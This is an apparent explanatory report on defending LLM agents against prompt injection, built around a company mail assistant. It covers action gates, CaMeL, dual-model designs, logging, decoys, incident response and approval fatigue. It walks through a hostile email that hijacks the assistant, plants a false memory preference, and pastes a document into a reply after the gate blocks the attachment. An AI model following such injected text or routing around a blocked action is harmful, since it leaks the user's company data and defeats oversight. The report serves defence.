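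If the application searches one large document index using its own account, it can return passages that the user has no right to open. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this to a familiar website flaw, where changing a reference in a request brings up somebody else's record. A careful designer stores each document's access list with its passages and, before ranking results, excludes passages the current user may not read. Code then checks permissions again when the assistant opens a document, because they can change after indexing. These checks do not stop the example attack if the employee may read the documents the attacker wants, but they limit the theft to what that employee can see.

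#### How an action gate decides

An action gate is default-deny if it refuses every call that no rule expressly permits. VeriWeave Govern has a slightly milder default, which sends unknown actions to a person. For a proposed action $x$, code first finds all the rules that match it and then computes

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\text{deny} & \text{if any matching rule forbids } x,\\ \text{review} & \text{otherwise, if a matching rule requires review,}\\ & \text{or required evidence is missing, or no rule matches,}\\ \text{allow} & \text{in all other cases.}\end{cases}$$

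A prohibition therefore takes precedence regardless of the order in which the code reads the rules, and a permissive rule added later can't cancel it. Evidence must be of the type the rule requires, so ten weaker documents can't replace an approved change record. For the mail assistant, the evidence for an outside recipient might be an entry in the company's register of suppliers. An attacker's address wouldn't be there, so the message would wait for a person to review it. If the message also had an internal document attached, a prohibition would match and the gate would refuse it outright.

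In 60,000 synthetic cases, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues found that the gate allowed nothing it should have stopped. This is weak evidence, because the program that generated the correct answers used the same scheme of evidence and review as the gate. Their tests with one part removed are more useful to a designer. The gate wrongly allowed 21% of all cases when prohibitions no longer took priority, and 13% when unknown actions no longer went to review.

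Two further limits apply once a call has passed the gate. An outbound allowlist names the only destinations the application may contact, and all others are blocked in code. The later Copilot flaws showed that the list should cover web requests as well as mail. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, and it suits the code that opens attachments. SC Media notes that sandboxes do not protect against misuse of the tools an agent needs for its job, and that agents have sometimes escaped from sandboxes.

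To judge which controls deserve this kind of reliance, Krakauer and Schaad ask whether a developer can write an automated test that proves the control works, and whether anyone can bypass it without finding a bug. A check that rejects expired access tokens does well on both questions, while removing hostile phrases from text does badly because an attacker can always rephrase. They devised the questions for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and tried them on a single file-transfer server. They conclude that good server code can't fix prompt injection, because the confusion arises inside the model after the text has left the server.

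### Fixing the plan before the model reads the mail

A gate checks each call separately, so it can miss an attack made up entirely of calls that look acceptable. Other designs restrict which calls can occur at all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. They share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

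In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request before code fetches any outside data. Code then carries out the list. If the user asks to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan has two steps: read today's calendar, and send an email to John Doe's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, although it can change the body of the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends the same order, with no changes to the plan once execution begins.

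That still leaves the mail assistant seriously vulnerable. Suppose the plan is to read the supplier's email, search for what it asks about and reply. A hostile email can't add a step that sends a message to a new address, but it can influence the search terms and the text of the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection in an email the user is answering could make the assistant look up additional sensitive information and hide it in the reply using invisible characters.

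The two-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 as the "dual LLM", keeps untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. It works like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request. It can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text.
2. When a task requires reading such text, the privileged model asks for a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only process text.
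3. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only the name.
4. The privileged model writes its next call using the name, for example an instruction to send VAR2 to the address in VAR1.
5. The orchestrator replaces the names with the stored values at the moment of the call.

The privileged model can't follow an instruction it never reads. But the quarantined model reads everything, and an attacker can control its answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses this design. It finds that an injection can't add a call but can make an answer false, which the plan then uses. Separating the models therefore protects the choice of actions but not the data in them. In the paper's example, the injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, and the plan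 sends them.

### The example email in CaMeL

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that closes much of this gap. It combines the two-model pattern with labels on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its operation in roughly these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
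2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. Where a line requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns either allow or deny, with a reason.

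For the mail assistant's usual request, a summary of the overnight mail and an answer about delivery dates, a simplified program might be:

```
mail     = read_new_mail()
summary  = quarantined("Summarise these messages", mail)
question = quarantined("Pick the message about delivery dates", mail)
dates    = search_documents("delivery dates")
answer   = quarantined("Answer from these documents", question, dates)
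send_mail(to=question.sender, body=answer)
show_user(summary)
```

The new messages include the hostile email. Its instructions may completely override the quarantined model's original ones, but that model has no tools to carry them out. The program contains one search, whose wording came from the user, and one message.

The attacker's remaining option is to corrupt the values. Suppose the email persuades the quarantined model to pick it as the message about delivery dates and to copy a whole internal schedule into the answer. The program would then send the schedule to the attacker in what looks like a normal reply. Here the labels matter. Write $R(v)$ for the set of people who may read the value $v$. A value computed from two others may go only to people who could read both, so

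$$R(\text{answer}) = R(\text{question}) \cap R(\text{dates}).$$

The employee and the attacker are allowed to read the attacker's email. The company's staff and its real supplier are allowed to read the schedule. Only the employee is allowed to read both, so a policy that restricts mail to permitted readers denies the call. If the real supplier had sent the question, it would have been allowed to read both the email and the schedule, and the reply would have gone out. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same protection against an injection that changes a recipient's address or a file's name.

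Even with these controls, an attacker can use the summary to deliver a false notice about changed payment details, because the employee is allowed to read everything in it and no policy blocks it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* identifies a subtler leak in plans that branch. For example, a program might send one harmless message if some private notes contain a certain fact and a different one if they don't. Neither message quotes the notes, but anyone who sees which one arrives learns the fact. Labels that track the data but not the program's branches don't detect this leak.

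CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each call as it comes, so if it refuses one, the earlier work is wasted. One of CaMeLoT's sample plans reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from the messages, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and tests rules such as "no direct message ever goes to an untrusted recipient" on every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The translation simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

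### Narrower designs and the Rule of Two

Applications that do less can use much simpler designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the strictest of these the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as giving the customer a link to their last order. It never receives the action's result, so hostile data cannot reach it that way.

The map-reduce pattern handles many documents at once. For example, to collect this month's invoices for the accounts department, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Another model then writes the email with the matching files, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly included. In context minimisation, code removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a database query, so a customer who demands a huge discount on a car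 can't influence the wording of the quote. The sixth pattern, code-then-execute, is the general form of CaMeL's program.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two can be applied with no special architecture. As SC Media states it, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems;
- it changes state externally.

It generalises what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three. The company could let it draft mail but not send it, block its access to internal documents, or let it read mail only from colleagues. If the assistant needs all three, a person has to approve its actions.

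The rule is useful early in a design discussion but too coarse to settle the design. An assistant that reads outsiders' mail and can write to colleagues, but can't open any documents, arguably has only two of the properties. An attacker could still use it to ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action, one of the goals that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list. Memory also complicates the count, because a malicious note saved in one session can reach a later session that has more access.

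### What separation costs

The usual objection to separating components is that the system completes fewer tasks. The revised version of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls this "comparable task performance" and says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injection attacks in the same test.

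The average loss of seven points depends on the mix of tasks. The supplier's new order form is a hard case because the privileged model isn't allowed to read the email that contains the necessary steps, so a plan written beforehand can't include returning the form to the logistics department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant should need untrusted data to choose or order its actions, so they expect fixed plans to reduce usefulness only slightly in most cases. That seems right for summaries and simple replies, but too optimistic for the users companies hope to sell agents to, who want to hand over their correspondence.

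Someone also has to write the policies. In the CaMeL example, the policy blocks the legitimate reply to the supplier along with the attack unless someone has recorded that the supplier may see the delivery schedule. A company has thousands of such documents, and most of its access lists cover staff, not suppliers.

In VeriWeave Govern, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested a gate with cautious rules on 150 scenarios from EU and Austrian regulation. Two human annotators agreed on every scenario and would have allowed 80 of the proposed actions. The gate sent 30 of those 80 to a person for review, which is more than a third of the permissible actions and 20% of all scenarios. Two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, also made 30 errors of this kind. Gemma 4 31B, a language model acting as judge, made four errors in total, only one of which held up a permissible action. None of the four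 systems allowed anything the annotators would have stopped.

On those figures a language model looks like the better gatekeeper, but the scenarios were regulatory cases, not the emails written to deceive the judge that deterministic gates are meant to handle. The 30 unnecessary reviews came from rules that the researchers deliberately wrote more cautiously than the annotators would have. More specific rules could remove many of these reviews but would require more policy writing. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that too many reviews are dangerous because teams start to bypass the gate or approve mechanically.

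Defenders of separation reply that a wrongly approved message does more harm than an unnecessary review, because the review only takes up somebody's time and the message can't be recalled. They also question the comparison with an undefended general-purpose agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They would have designers ask which useful agents they can build safely today, and accept that these won't do everything. For the mail assistant, that could mean following a fixed plan for summaries and routine replies, and writing a draft for the user to approve when an email calls for something unusual.

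### What production systems use

Few products have adopted the more elaborate designs. According to an SC Media article written after April 2026, no mainstream agent harness (the program that surrounds a model and gives it tools) uses CaMeL or the two-model pattern. The article names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. This is one author's survey, and most of the products named are coding tools, so other kinds of product may well use such designs. The article also says that no production-grade implementation of CaMeL exists, so a company that wanted one for its mail assistant would have to build it.

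The simpler limits are more common. According to the same article, most harnesses come with some form of sandbox, although users often have to switch it on. Claude Code has an optional one that uses the operating system's kernel to restrict file and network access. OpenClaw, another agent, can run its tool calls in a separate container for each session, though according to its documentation this isn't a perfect security boundary. Among consumer products, OpenAI's Atlas browser applies least privilege by offering a mode without the user's account credentials, and Gemini's refusal to load external images is a small outbound restriction. The article reports finding no single project that fully provides sealed tools, since the broker process that would hold the credentials and make the calls is missing.

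A team can introduce an action gate gradually. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest first recording the agent's proposed actions without blocking any. The gate then makes decisions without enforcing them, while staff compare those decisions with what the company actually does. Next, the team enforces the clearest permissions and prohibitions, and extends them only once it knows how many reviews they produce. If the same unknown action keeps coming up for review, the team should add a rule for it and leave the cautious default in place.

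## The case for assuming compromise: detecting, containing and undoing

Some attacks get past even a well-built gate. The gate will release a confidential price list if someone has marked it as public. It also doesn't check summaries for false payment details. Advocates of assuming compromise expect such failures to continue, so they focus on detecting attacks quickly, limiting their reach and reversing their effects.

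The idea comes from ordinary computer security. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* recalls that a decade ago defenders gave up trying to stop every piece of malware from running and began to plan for machines that attackers already controlled. Sophos wants companies to treat language models in the same way. (It sells security services, as does AWS, another prominent supporter of this view.)

A hijacked assistant is hard to notice because it has valid credentials and uses its normal tools. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, compares a misbehaving agent to an insider threat, meaning an employee who misuses legitimate access. The evidence is in which actions the assistant takes, in what order and at whose request. Scanning for unfamiliar programs won't reveal a hijacked assistant or an insider.

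### What to record

Investigators need records of every model call and tool call, and the application has to start keeping them before an incident. The AWS team that helps customers with security incidents often finds that they have no logs of prompts, searches or agents' decisions, and nobody can recreate those logs afterwards (Saul, 2025, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*).

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists the fields that an application should log. The table shows the most useful ones for the point in the example attack when the model requests internal documents. The last two rows aren't in the Coalition's list, but an application with origin labels and an action gate can supply them.

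| Field | Entry in the example attack | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time, session and trace number | 08:02:06, with the same trace number as the earlier mail download | Which steps belong to one request |
| Identity | The employee and, separately, the assistant acting for her | Whether a person or a program acted |
| Prompt | The full text, including the hostile email | Where the instruction came from |
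| Model output | The raw text of the proposed search | What the model asked for before any code altered it |
| Model version | The version in use that morning | Whether a recent update changed its behaviour |
| Retrieved documents | Two internal specifications | What the attacker may now have |
| Tool call | The search tool, its arguments and its result | Whether the search succeeded |
| Origin of each argument | Search terms from an outsider's email | Whether outside text influenced the action |
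| Gate decision | Allowed, with the number of the rule | Which rule needs repair |

Investigators need the raw output because a model may respond differently to the same prompt a second time, so replaying the request may not reproduce the problem.

Identity needs care because the mail assistant sends from the employee's own account. If it also logs in as her, the mail server's log shows only that she sent the price list, and the company may question the wrong person. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends that every agent have its own identity, narrowly scoped temporary credentials, and a traceable chain of authorisation for each action. The mail assistant would attach its own identity, the employee's identity and the session number to each call, and every tool would copy them into its own log.

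Origin labels have to stay attached when content is copied. When the assistant saves a note based on an email, the note should keep a reference to that email. Otherwise, by the next session the note looks like something the employee wrote herself. Sophos advises companies to log every write to memory as a security event.

The logs also need protection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider an insider who can abuse the logging system or prevent a rollback, and they propose dividing these powers among different people. Write-once storage stops anyone from altering the logs, but they still contain employees' mail, so the company has to restrict who can read them. Analysts who search the logs with a language model also expose that model to the hostile email. The Coalition warns that attackers may target AI investigation tools and suggests running those tools in a sandbox.

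### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or password that no legitimate task requires. For example, the company might create a document called "Supplier bank details, master copy" with invented contents. An alert that the document has been opened needs little interpretation, because nobody has a reason to open it. The Coalition lists honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) under a type of playbook meant to disrupt attackers or gather intelligence about them, but none of its six sample playbooks uses one.

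When an application automatically retrieves documents by vector search, the search returns whatever is closest to the query, so an innocent question about supplier payments could bring up a decoy document and put its invented bank details in the answer. It is safer to keep the decoy out of automatic retrieval and raise an alert only when the assistant explicitly opens or attaches it.

A false password in an otherwise ordinary document triggers an alert when someone tries to log in with it, perhaps days after the document leaked. That is too late to stop the theft, but the alert may be the only sign that it happened.

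### Baselines and minutes of exposure

A behavioural baseline describes what an application normally does, so that code can flag departures from it. For the mail assistant, the baseline might cover how many documents it opens per session and how often it writes to a new recipient. A simple version counts how often each tool call follows another. Code can then score a new call $c_t$ by how rarely it has followed the previous one:

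$$s(c_t) = -\log_2 P(c_t \mid c_{t-1}).$$

A step that follows half the time scores 1, and one that follows once in 1,024 times scores 10. Code can add up the scores to flag a session in which several steps are each a little unusual. In the example attack, a document search after an external email might score low, but sending the documents to a new address should score high.

In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS published guidance on detection and response for companies running or developing agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they recommend monitoring the highest-risk agents first and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. Baselines built for human users don't transfer well to agents. For example, a coding agent that starts many processes at once will look abnormal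 by those baselines.

Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents keep running during the month when the rules are least reliable. A company could let the mail assistant write drafts but not send them for those 30 days. It could also rely on decoys and fixed rules, which need no baseline. But if an attacker is already active that month, the baseline may still record the attack as normal behaviour.

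A baseline also goes out of date when the company changes the model or the users change their habits. AWS therefore recommends "living baselines" that adapt as the agent does. But an attacker can exploit this adaptation by taking slightly more each week, which shifts what counts as normal.

The guidance also proposes a measure called attack surface minutes, the time for which a vulnerability remains exploitable before controls contain it. It adapts dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a system, but starts counting when the weakness appears, even if nobody has exploited it yet. Suppose an administrator accidentally deletes the rule on attachments at 09:00. If the company checks its rules once a night, at 01:00, the exposure lasts at least 960 minutes. A check every five minutes would find the error by 09:05. Rittenhouse and Johnson use the measure to decide when to replace periodic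 scans with continuous monitoring, and manual triage with automatic containment.

The measure works best for specific faults, such as a missing rule. For prompt injection in general, the measured time would have no end, because the model's tendency to follow hostile text has no complete fix. Minutes are also a coarse unit because, as Help Net Security notes, agents act in milliseconds, and the mail assistant needs only one message to leak a document.

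### The response ladder

After an alert, either code or a member of staff has to decide how much to stop. The table lists five responses from least to most disruptive. The triggers and authorities are suggestions for the mail assistant, based on the published guides.

| Response | Trigger | Who may order it | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one call | The call breaks a rule | Code, automatically | One action, while the user carries on |
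| Suspend the session | The assistant retries a blocked action, opens a decoy or departs sharply from the baseline | Code, automatically; the analyst on duty may restore it | One user's current request |
| Revoke credentials | Suspicious calls continue after suspension, or a password or token may have leaked | Code for one user's temporary tokens; the analyst on duty for a shared account | Access to mail and documents, for one user or for all |
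| Close outbound traffic | Data is leaving by an unknown route, or the same attack appears in several mailboxes | The incident commander, with the head of the affected department | Replies and web requests for everyone, while summaries continue |
| Shut down the application | Harm continues and nobody knows the cause, or planted text has spread through a shared index | The incident commander; an engineer carries it out | Everything |

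Under the Coalition's table of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for the final step, taking a model offline. An AI engineer does it after consulting the legal team, and the communications staff only need to be told that it has happened.

Blocking one call may achieve little if the agent can reach its goal another way. For example, a model that can't attach a document can paste its text into the message. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also raises this problem. Such workarounds are the reason to suspend the session when the assistant retries a blocked action. According to Help Net Security, the SANS-AWS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.

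The guidance departs from the ladder by triggering four kinds of containment at once:

- revoking credentials and suspending sessions;
- blocking outbound traffic;
- disabling tools and freezing the agent's state;
- restricting access to data and recording more detail.

For a single session of the mail assistant, this seems right. One employee loses a few minutes, whereas escalating step by step would give the attacker more time. Applying all four to every user is a much bigger decision. Saul warns that containment improvised by customers can do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway can leave incomplete work in other systems, and isolating a document index can take down every service that uses it. He recommends preparing a decision tree for each component in advance, listing the options, the harm each would do to the business and the name of someone with authority to accept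 that harm.

AWS also distinguishes between responses that companies can automate safely and those that need human judgement. For the mail assistant, it would be sensible to automate any step that affects only one user and that staff can easily reverse. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises making containment reversible and stopping the ongoing harm first. Its advice for a misused agent includes switching to read-only tools, a useful alternative to a complete shutdown. Employees would still get their summaries but would have to write their own replies for the day.

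The right response also depends on where the attack entered. The Coalition's playbook for prompt injection has three branches. If a user typed the injection, code suspends the session and alerts a person to review it. If it came from retrieved content, code filters or re-ranks that content. If it was in the agent's own configuration, the agent goes offline. In the example attack, suspending the employee's session protects only her, because the same email may be in two hundred other mailboxes. Responders also have to quarantine any other copies.

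Responders also need to preserve evidence. The Coalition tells them to make forensic copies before containment, including the state of the vector database, but an attack that takes seconds can finish before the copying does. Freezing the session solves most of this problem, because it stops the assistant and preserves its prompt and memory. Resetting the memory, which the Coalition lists as a containment measure, destroys evidence unless someone has copied it first.

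Microsoft says standard instructions for security teams don't cover steps such as revoking an agent's identity, quarantining a model's endpoint or retrieving its full prompt history. Analysts then improvise, which takes longer and produces inconsistent results. Microsoft suggests automating the steps in playbooks, and the Coalition recommends practising with realistic scenarios every quarter.

### Repairing the damage

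Repair starts with a list of everything the assistant did while it was under the attacker's influence, which the tool logs should provide. Staff can delete a forwarding rule, cancel a meeting invitation or move a file back, but they need a backup to restore anything the assistant overwrote. The SANS-AWS guidance calls for unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Matsuoka (2026) explains in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that if an agent has access to its own backups, one attack can destroy both the data and the backups.

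#### How a planted memory restarts the attack

Suppose the sender of the hostile email also asks the assistant to remember to always answer their queries with the relevant specifications. The assistant saves this as one of the employee's preferences. Responders later suspend the session, replace the credentials and delete the email from every mailbox. They see no remaining sign of the attack, so they restore the service.

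The next morning, code loads the employee's saved preferences into a new prompt, as usual. They include the attacker's instruction, which now appears to be the employee's own. The attacker sends an innocent question about a delivery, which contains nothing for an input classifier to catch, and the assistant attaches the specifications to its answer. Sophos compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that opens in every session.

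Matsuoka makes the same point about larger systems. Deleting an email doesn't remove a memory it planted, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious plug-in. His main concern is that dormant instructions could spread across many agents and trigger mass destruction. He found no public record of the complete sequence, but researchers have demonstrated the separate parts, including memory poisoning, in experiments.

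An ordinary rollback can bring back the planted text. If the note entered memory on Friday morning and the latest backup ran on Friday night, restoring that backup also restores the note. Thursday's backup is clean, but it lacks everything the employee legitimately saved on Friday.

Origin labels allow staff to remove the planted text without losing the rest. Code starts with a set $T_0$ that contains only the hostile email and repeatedly adds every record derived from something already in the set,

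$$T_{k+1} = T_k \cup \{\, r : r \text{ has a source in } T_k \,\},$$

until nothing new appears. The set might grow to include the saved preference, that morning's summary and a second note based on the summary. It will usually be too large. A summary of forty emails is in the set because one of them was hostile, so staff have to delete it and create a new one from the other thirty-nine. Without labels, they have to search by wording, which misses paraphrases, or delete everything saved since the email arrived.

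Staff have to clean the search index separately because it keeps its own copy of each passage, which may remain available to the assistant after the original document is deleted. They have to delete the affected entries, rebuild them from clean documents, then search for the planted text to confirm it no longer appears.

The Coalition's playbook for memory attacks starts before anyone has noticed a theft, with code that monitors new memory entries for duplicates, shifts in meaning and suspicious links between topics. If an entry looks malicious, code blocks access to that part of the memory, isolates the session and sends analysts a snapshot. The analysts compare the snapshot with earlier harmless entries, delete or relabel what the attacker planted, and reset the agent if the entry has affected its planning.

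#### Permissions, filters and regression tests

The company also has to fix whatever allowed the attack. Staff check whether the assistant shared a folder or granted anyone access, and whether it needed access to the stolen documents. They add the email and some variants to the classifier's training examples.

The attack should also become a regression test, which the company runs before every new release to check that an old fault hasn't returned. The test should check whether a document leaves the application, since a polite refusal from the model proves little if the tool call still goes ahead. An action gate needs only one run per case because it is deterministic. A model needs many. If an attack succeeds with probability $q$ on each try, the probability that $n$ independent tries all fail is

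$$(1-q)^n.$$

If an attack has a $q$ = 5% chance of succeeding on each try, twenty tries in a row will all fail about 36% of the time, so twenty clean runs are weak evidence of a repair. It takes 59 tries to bring that probability below 5%.

The Coalition recommends restoring service in stages under closer monitoring, and reviewing the incident within one or two weeks of resolving it.

### Approval before or reversal after

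Many applications ask a person to approve risky actions before they run. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for reviewing the results afterwards in *GoEX*, which describes a system for running the actions that a language model proposes. They argue that people judge results more easily than proposals, because it's hard to predict what a piece of code will do but often easy to see what it did. They accept that some work, such as an audit report, may call for checking the process instead.

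Letting the model act first is safe only if the user can undo the action or knows how bad the result could be. For a database, GoEX offers two ways to undo:

- Reversal: the model writes a second operation that cancels the first, for example deleting a record that it has just added.
- Versioning: the database holds the change as provisional until the user accepts it or returns to the previous state.

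Reversal lets other users keep working, but it relies on the model to write a correct undo operation. GoEX therefore tests both the original operation and its undo on a small, isolated imitation of the database. Versioning guarantees the result but slows the system down. For files, GoEX uses Git, which keeps earlier versions.

For online services, GoEX looks up how to undo each action in a table. If the table has no entry, the model suggests one and GoEX records whether it worked, so the model should make a particular mistake only once. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the actions in it. Patil and colleagues also suggest giving each agent session an identifier that services recognise, so that a service could find and reverse every action from that session.

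GoEX was designed mainly to handle a model's mistakes. Reversal is less reliable under attack because the same hijacked model may write the action, its reversal and the test of both. Versioning is more reliable in that case because the model plays no part in the undo.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can recall a sent email. They fall back on permissions that limit the possible damage, for example by letting the assistant read mail but not send it. Even when an action can be undone, it may already have disclosed information. The assistant can delete a Slack message, but a colleague may have read it first.

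#### How carefully people approve

The case for reversal is stronger because people don't check each permission prompt carefully. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

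Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed steady.

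These are a developer's figures for its own product, and the classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some attempts to exceed an agent's authority when prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Even so, the human result is poor enough to cast doubt on any design that depends on frequent approval.

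Smaller studies describe similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to make them go away. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. (Some reports involved both.)

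Approval prompts often make risky actions hard to recognise. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in that file. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Some of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they still suggest that users pay more attention to plans than to individual prompts.

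Several papers propose better approval prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, which offers permissions with a limited scope, and users granted them 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone and giving stronger warnings when it can't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with sequences in which each step is allowed but the combined effect isn't. Its approval screen links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect. For the mail assistant, the screen might show that a message would send text from two internal documents to an outsider, and that the assistant opened those documents after reading the outsider's email.

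#### What to do about email

A simple calculation helps to decide which actions need approval. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful, $r$ the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, $h$ the harm left after any undo, and $c$ the cost of interrupting someone. A prompt is worthwhile when

$$p \, r \, h > c.$$

Moving a message between folders has an $h$ close to zero because the user can move it back, while sending a confidential document to an outsider has a large $h$. Each unnecessary prompt lowers $r$ for the necessary ones, and if $r$ falls to the 5% that Anthropic's testers reached, the reviewer stops only one harmful action in twenty. The mail assistant should therefore let reversible actions proceed and save its prompts for outside recipients and sensitive content.

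The company can also make sending reversible for a short time. If code holds each outgoing message for ten minutes, the user or a detection system can cancel it. Suppliers rarely notice the delay, although someone who needs an immediate reply will want a way to skip it. The delay makes detection much more valuable, because an alert that fires after the model has acted can still arrive before the message leaves.

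Assuming compromise still requires some prevention. Rittenhouse and Johnson call default-deny at the tool call the most critical pattern for agent security, and they send high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is. Help Net Security regards the rest of their framework as a way to gain time until that check runs.

### The example attack as a timeline

In the following version of the attack, the mail assistant has one control for each function. Its action gate stops the assistant from attaching internal documents to messages for unknown addresses, but doesn't inspect the message text. Outgoing mail spends a second or two in a queue but has no ten-minute delay.

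| Time | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02:00 | The employee asks for a summary of the overnight mail | |
| 08:02:06 | The model reads the hostile email, opens two internal documents and saves a false preference | |
| 08:02:09 | The model proposes to send both documents as attachments, and the gate refuses | Preventive |
| 08:02:12 | The model pastes the first document into a message, and the message leaves | |
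| 08:02:13 | Code raises an alert because a message has gone to an address that the gate refused seconds earlier | Detective |
| 08:02:14 | Code suspends the session while a message with the second document is still in the queue | Responsive |
| 08:25 | An analyst copies the session and the logs, and confirms the attack | |
| 08:40 | The analyst finds the same email in eleven other mailboxes and quarantines it | |
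| 10:30 | Staff remove the email, the false preference and everything derived from them, and extend the gate's rule to the text of messages | Corrective |
| 13:00 | The assistant returns with read-only access for the rest of the day | |

The company loses one document instead of two. It would have lost neither if the gate had checked the text of messages or if code had held outgoing mail for even a minute. The false preference would have restarted the theft the next morning if staff had removed only the email.

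The suspension came 14 seconds after the employee's request, but the attack surface minutes were less favourable. The gate had ignored the text of messages since the company installed it, and continued to do so for every other employee until 10:30.

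## The case for varying controls with the application's risk class

The mail assistant now has filters, an action gate, origin labels, decoys and analysts on call. If the same company runs a website bot that answers questions about opening hours, that bot would gain almost nothing from most of these controls. Advocates of grading would assess how much harm each application could do and set the strength of its controls to match.

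Every control has drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate requests, gates delay permissible actions, and each unnecessary approval prompt makes people less careful with the next one. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, acknowledges in *Controls for agentic systems* that controls can be very onerous for developers. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

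A control is worthwhile only if it prevents losses greater than its cost. To take invented figures, suppose an analyst on call costs €100,000 a year and would stop one of the two attacks that would otherwise succeed in that time. The analyst is worth hiring for an application that loses €400,000 per attack, but not for a bot that loses €1,000. Most companies don't know even roughly how many attacks to expect or what each would cost, so they sort applications into a handful of classes instead of calculating a value for each application. Matching controls to potential harm is an old principle in security. An earlier edition of NIST's control catalogue, reproduced in *3.1 Selecting Security Control Baselines*, called for controls "commensurate with the potential adverse impact" of a breach.

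### What makes an application dangerous

A designer can grade an application on five properties:

- sensitivity of data: how much harm would follow if an outsider read or altered what the application can reach;
- exposure to untrusted content: who can get text in front of the model;
- power to act: which tools the application has, on which systems, and whether it can change anything there or only read;
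- autonomy: how much it does before a person checks;
- reversibility: how much of the harm the company could undo.

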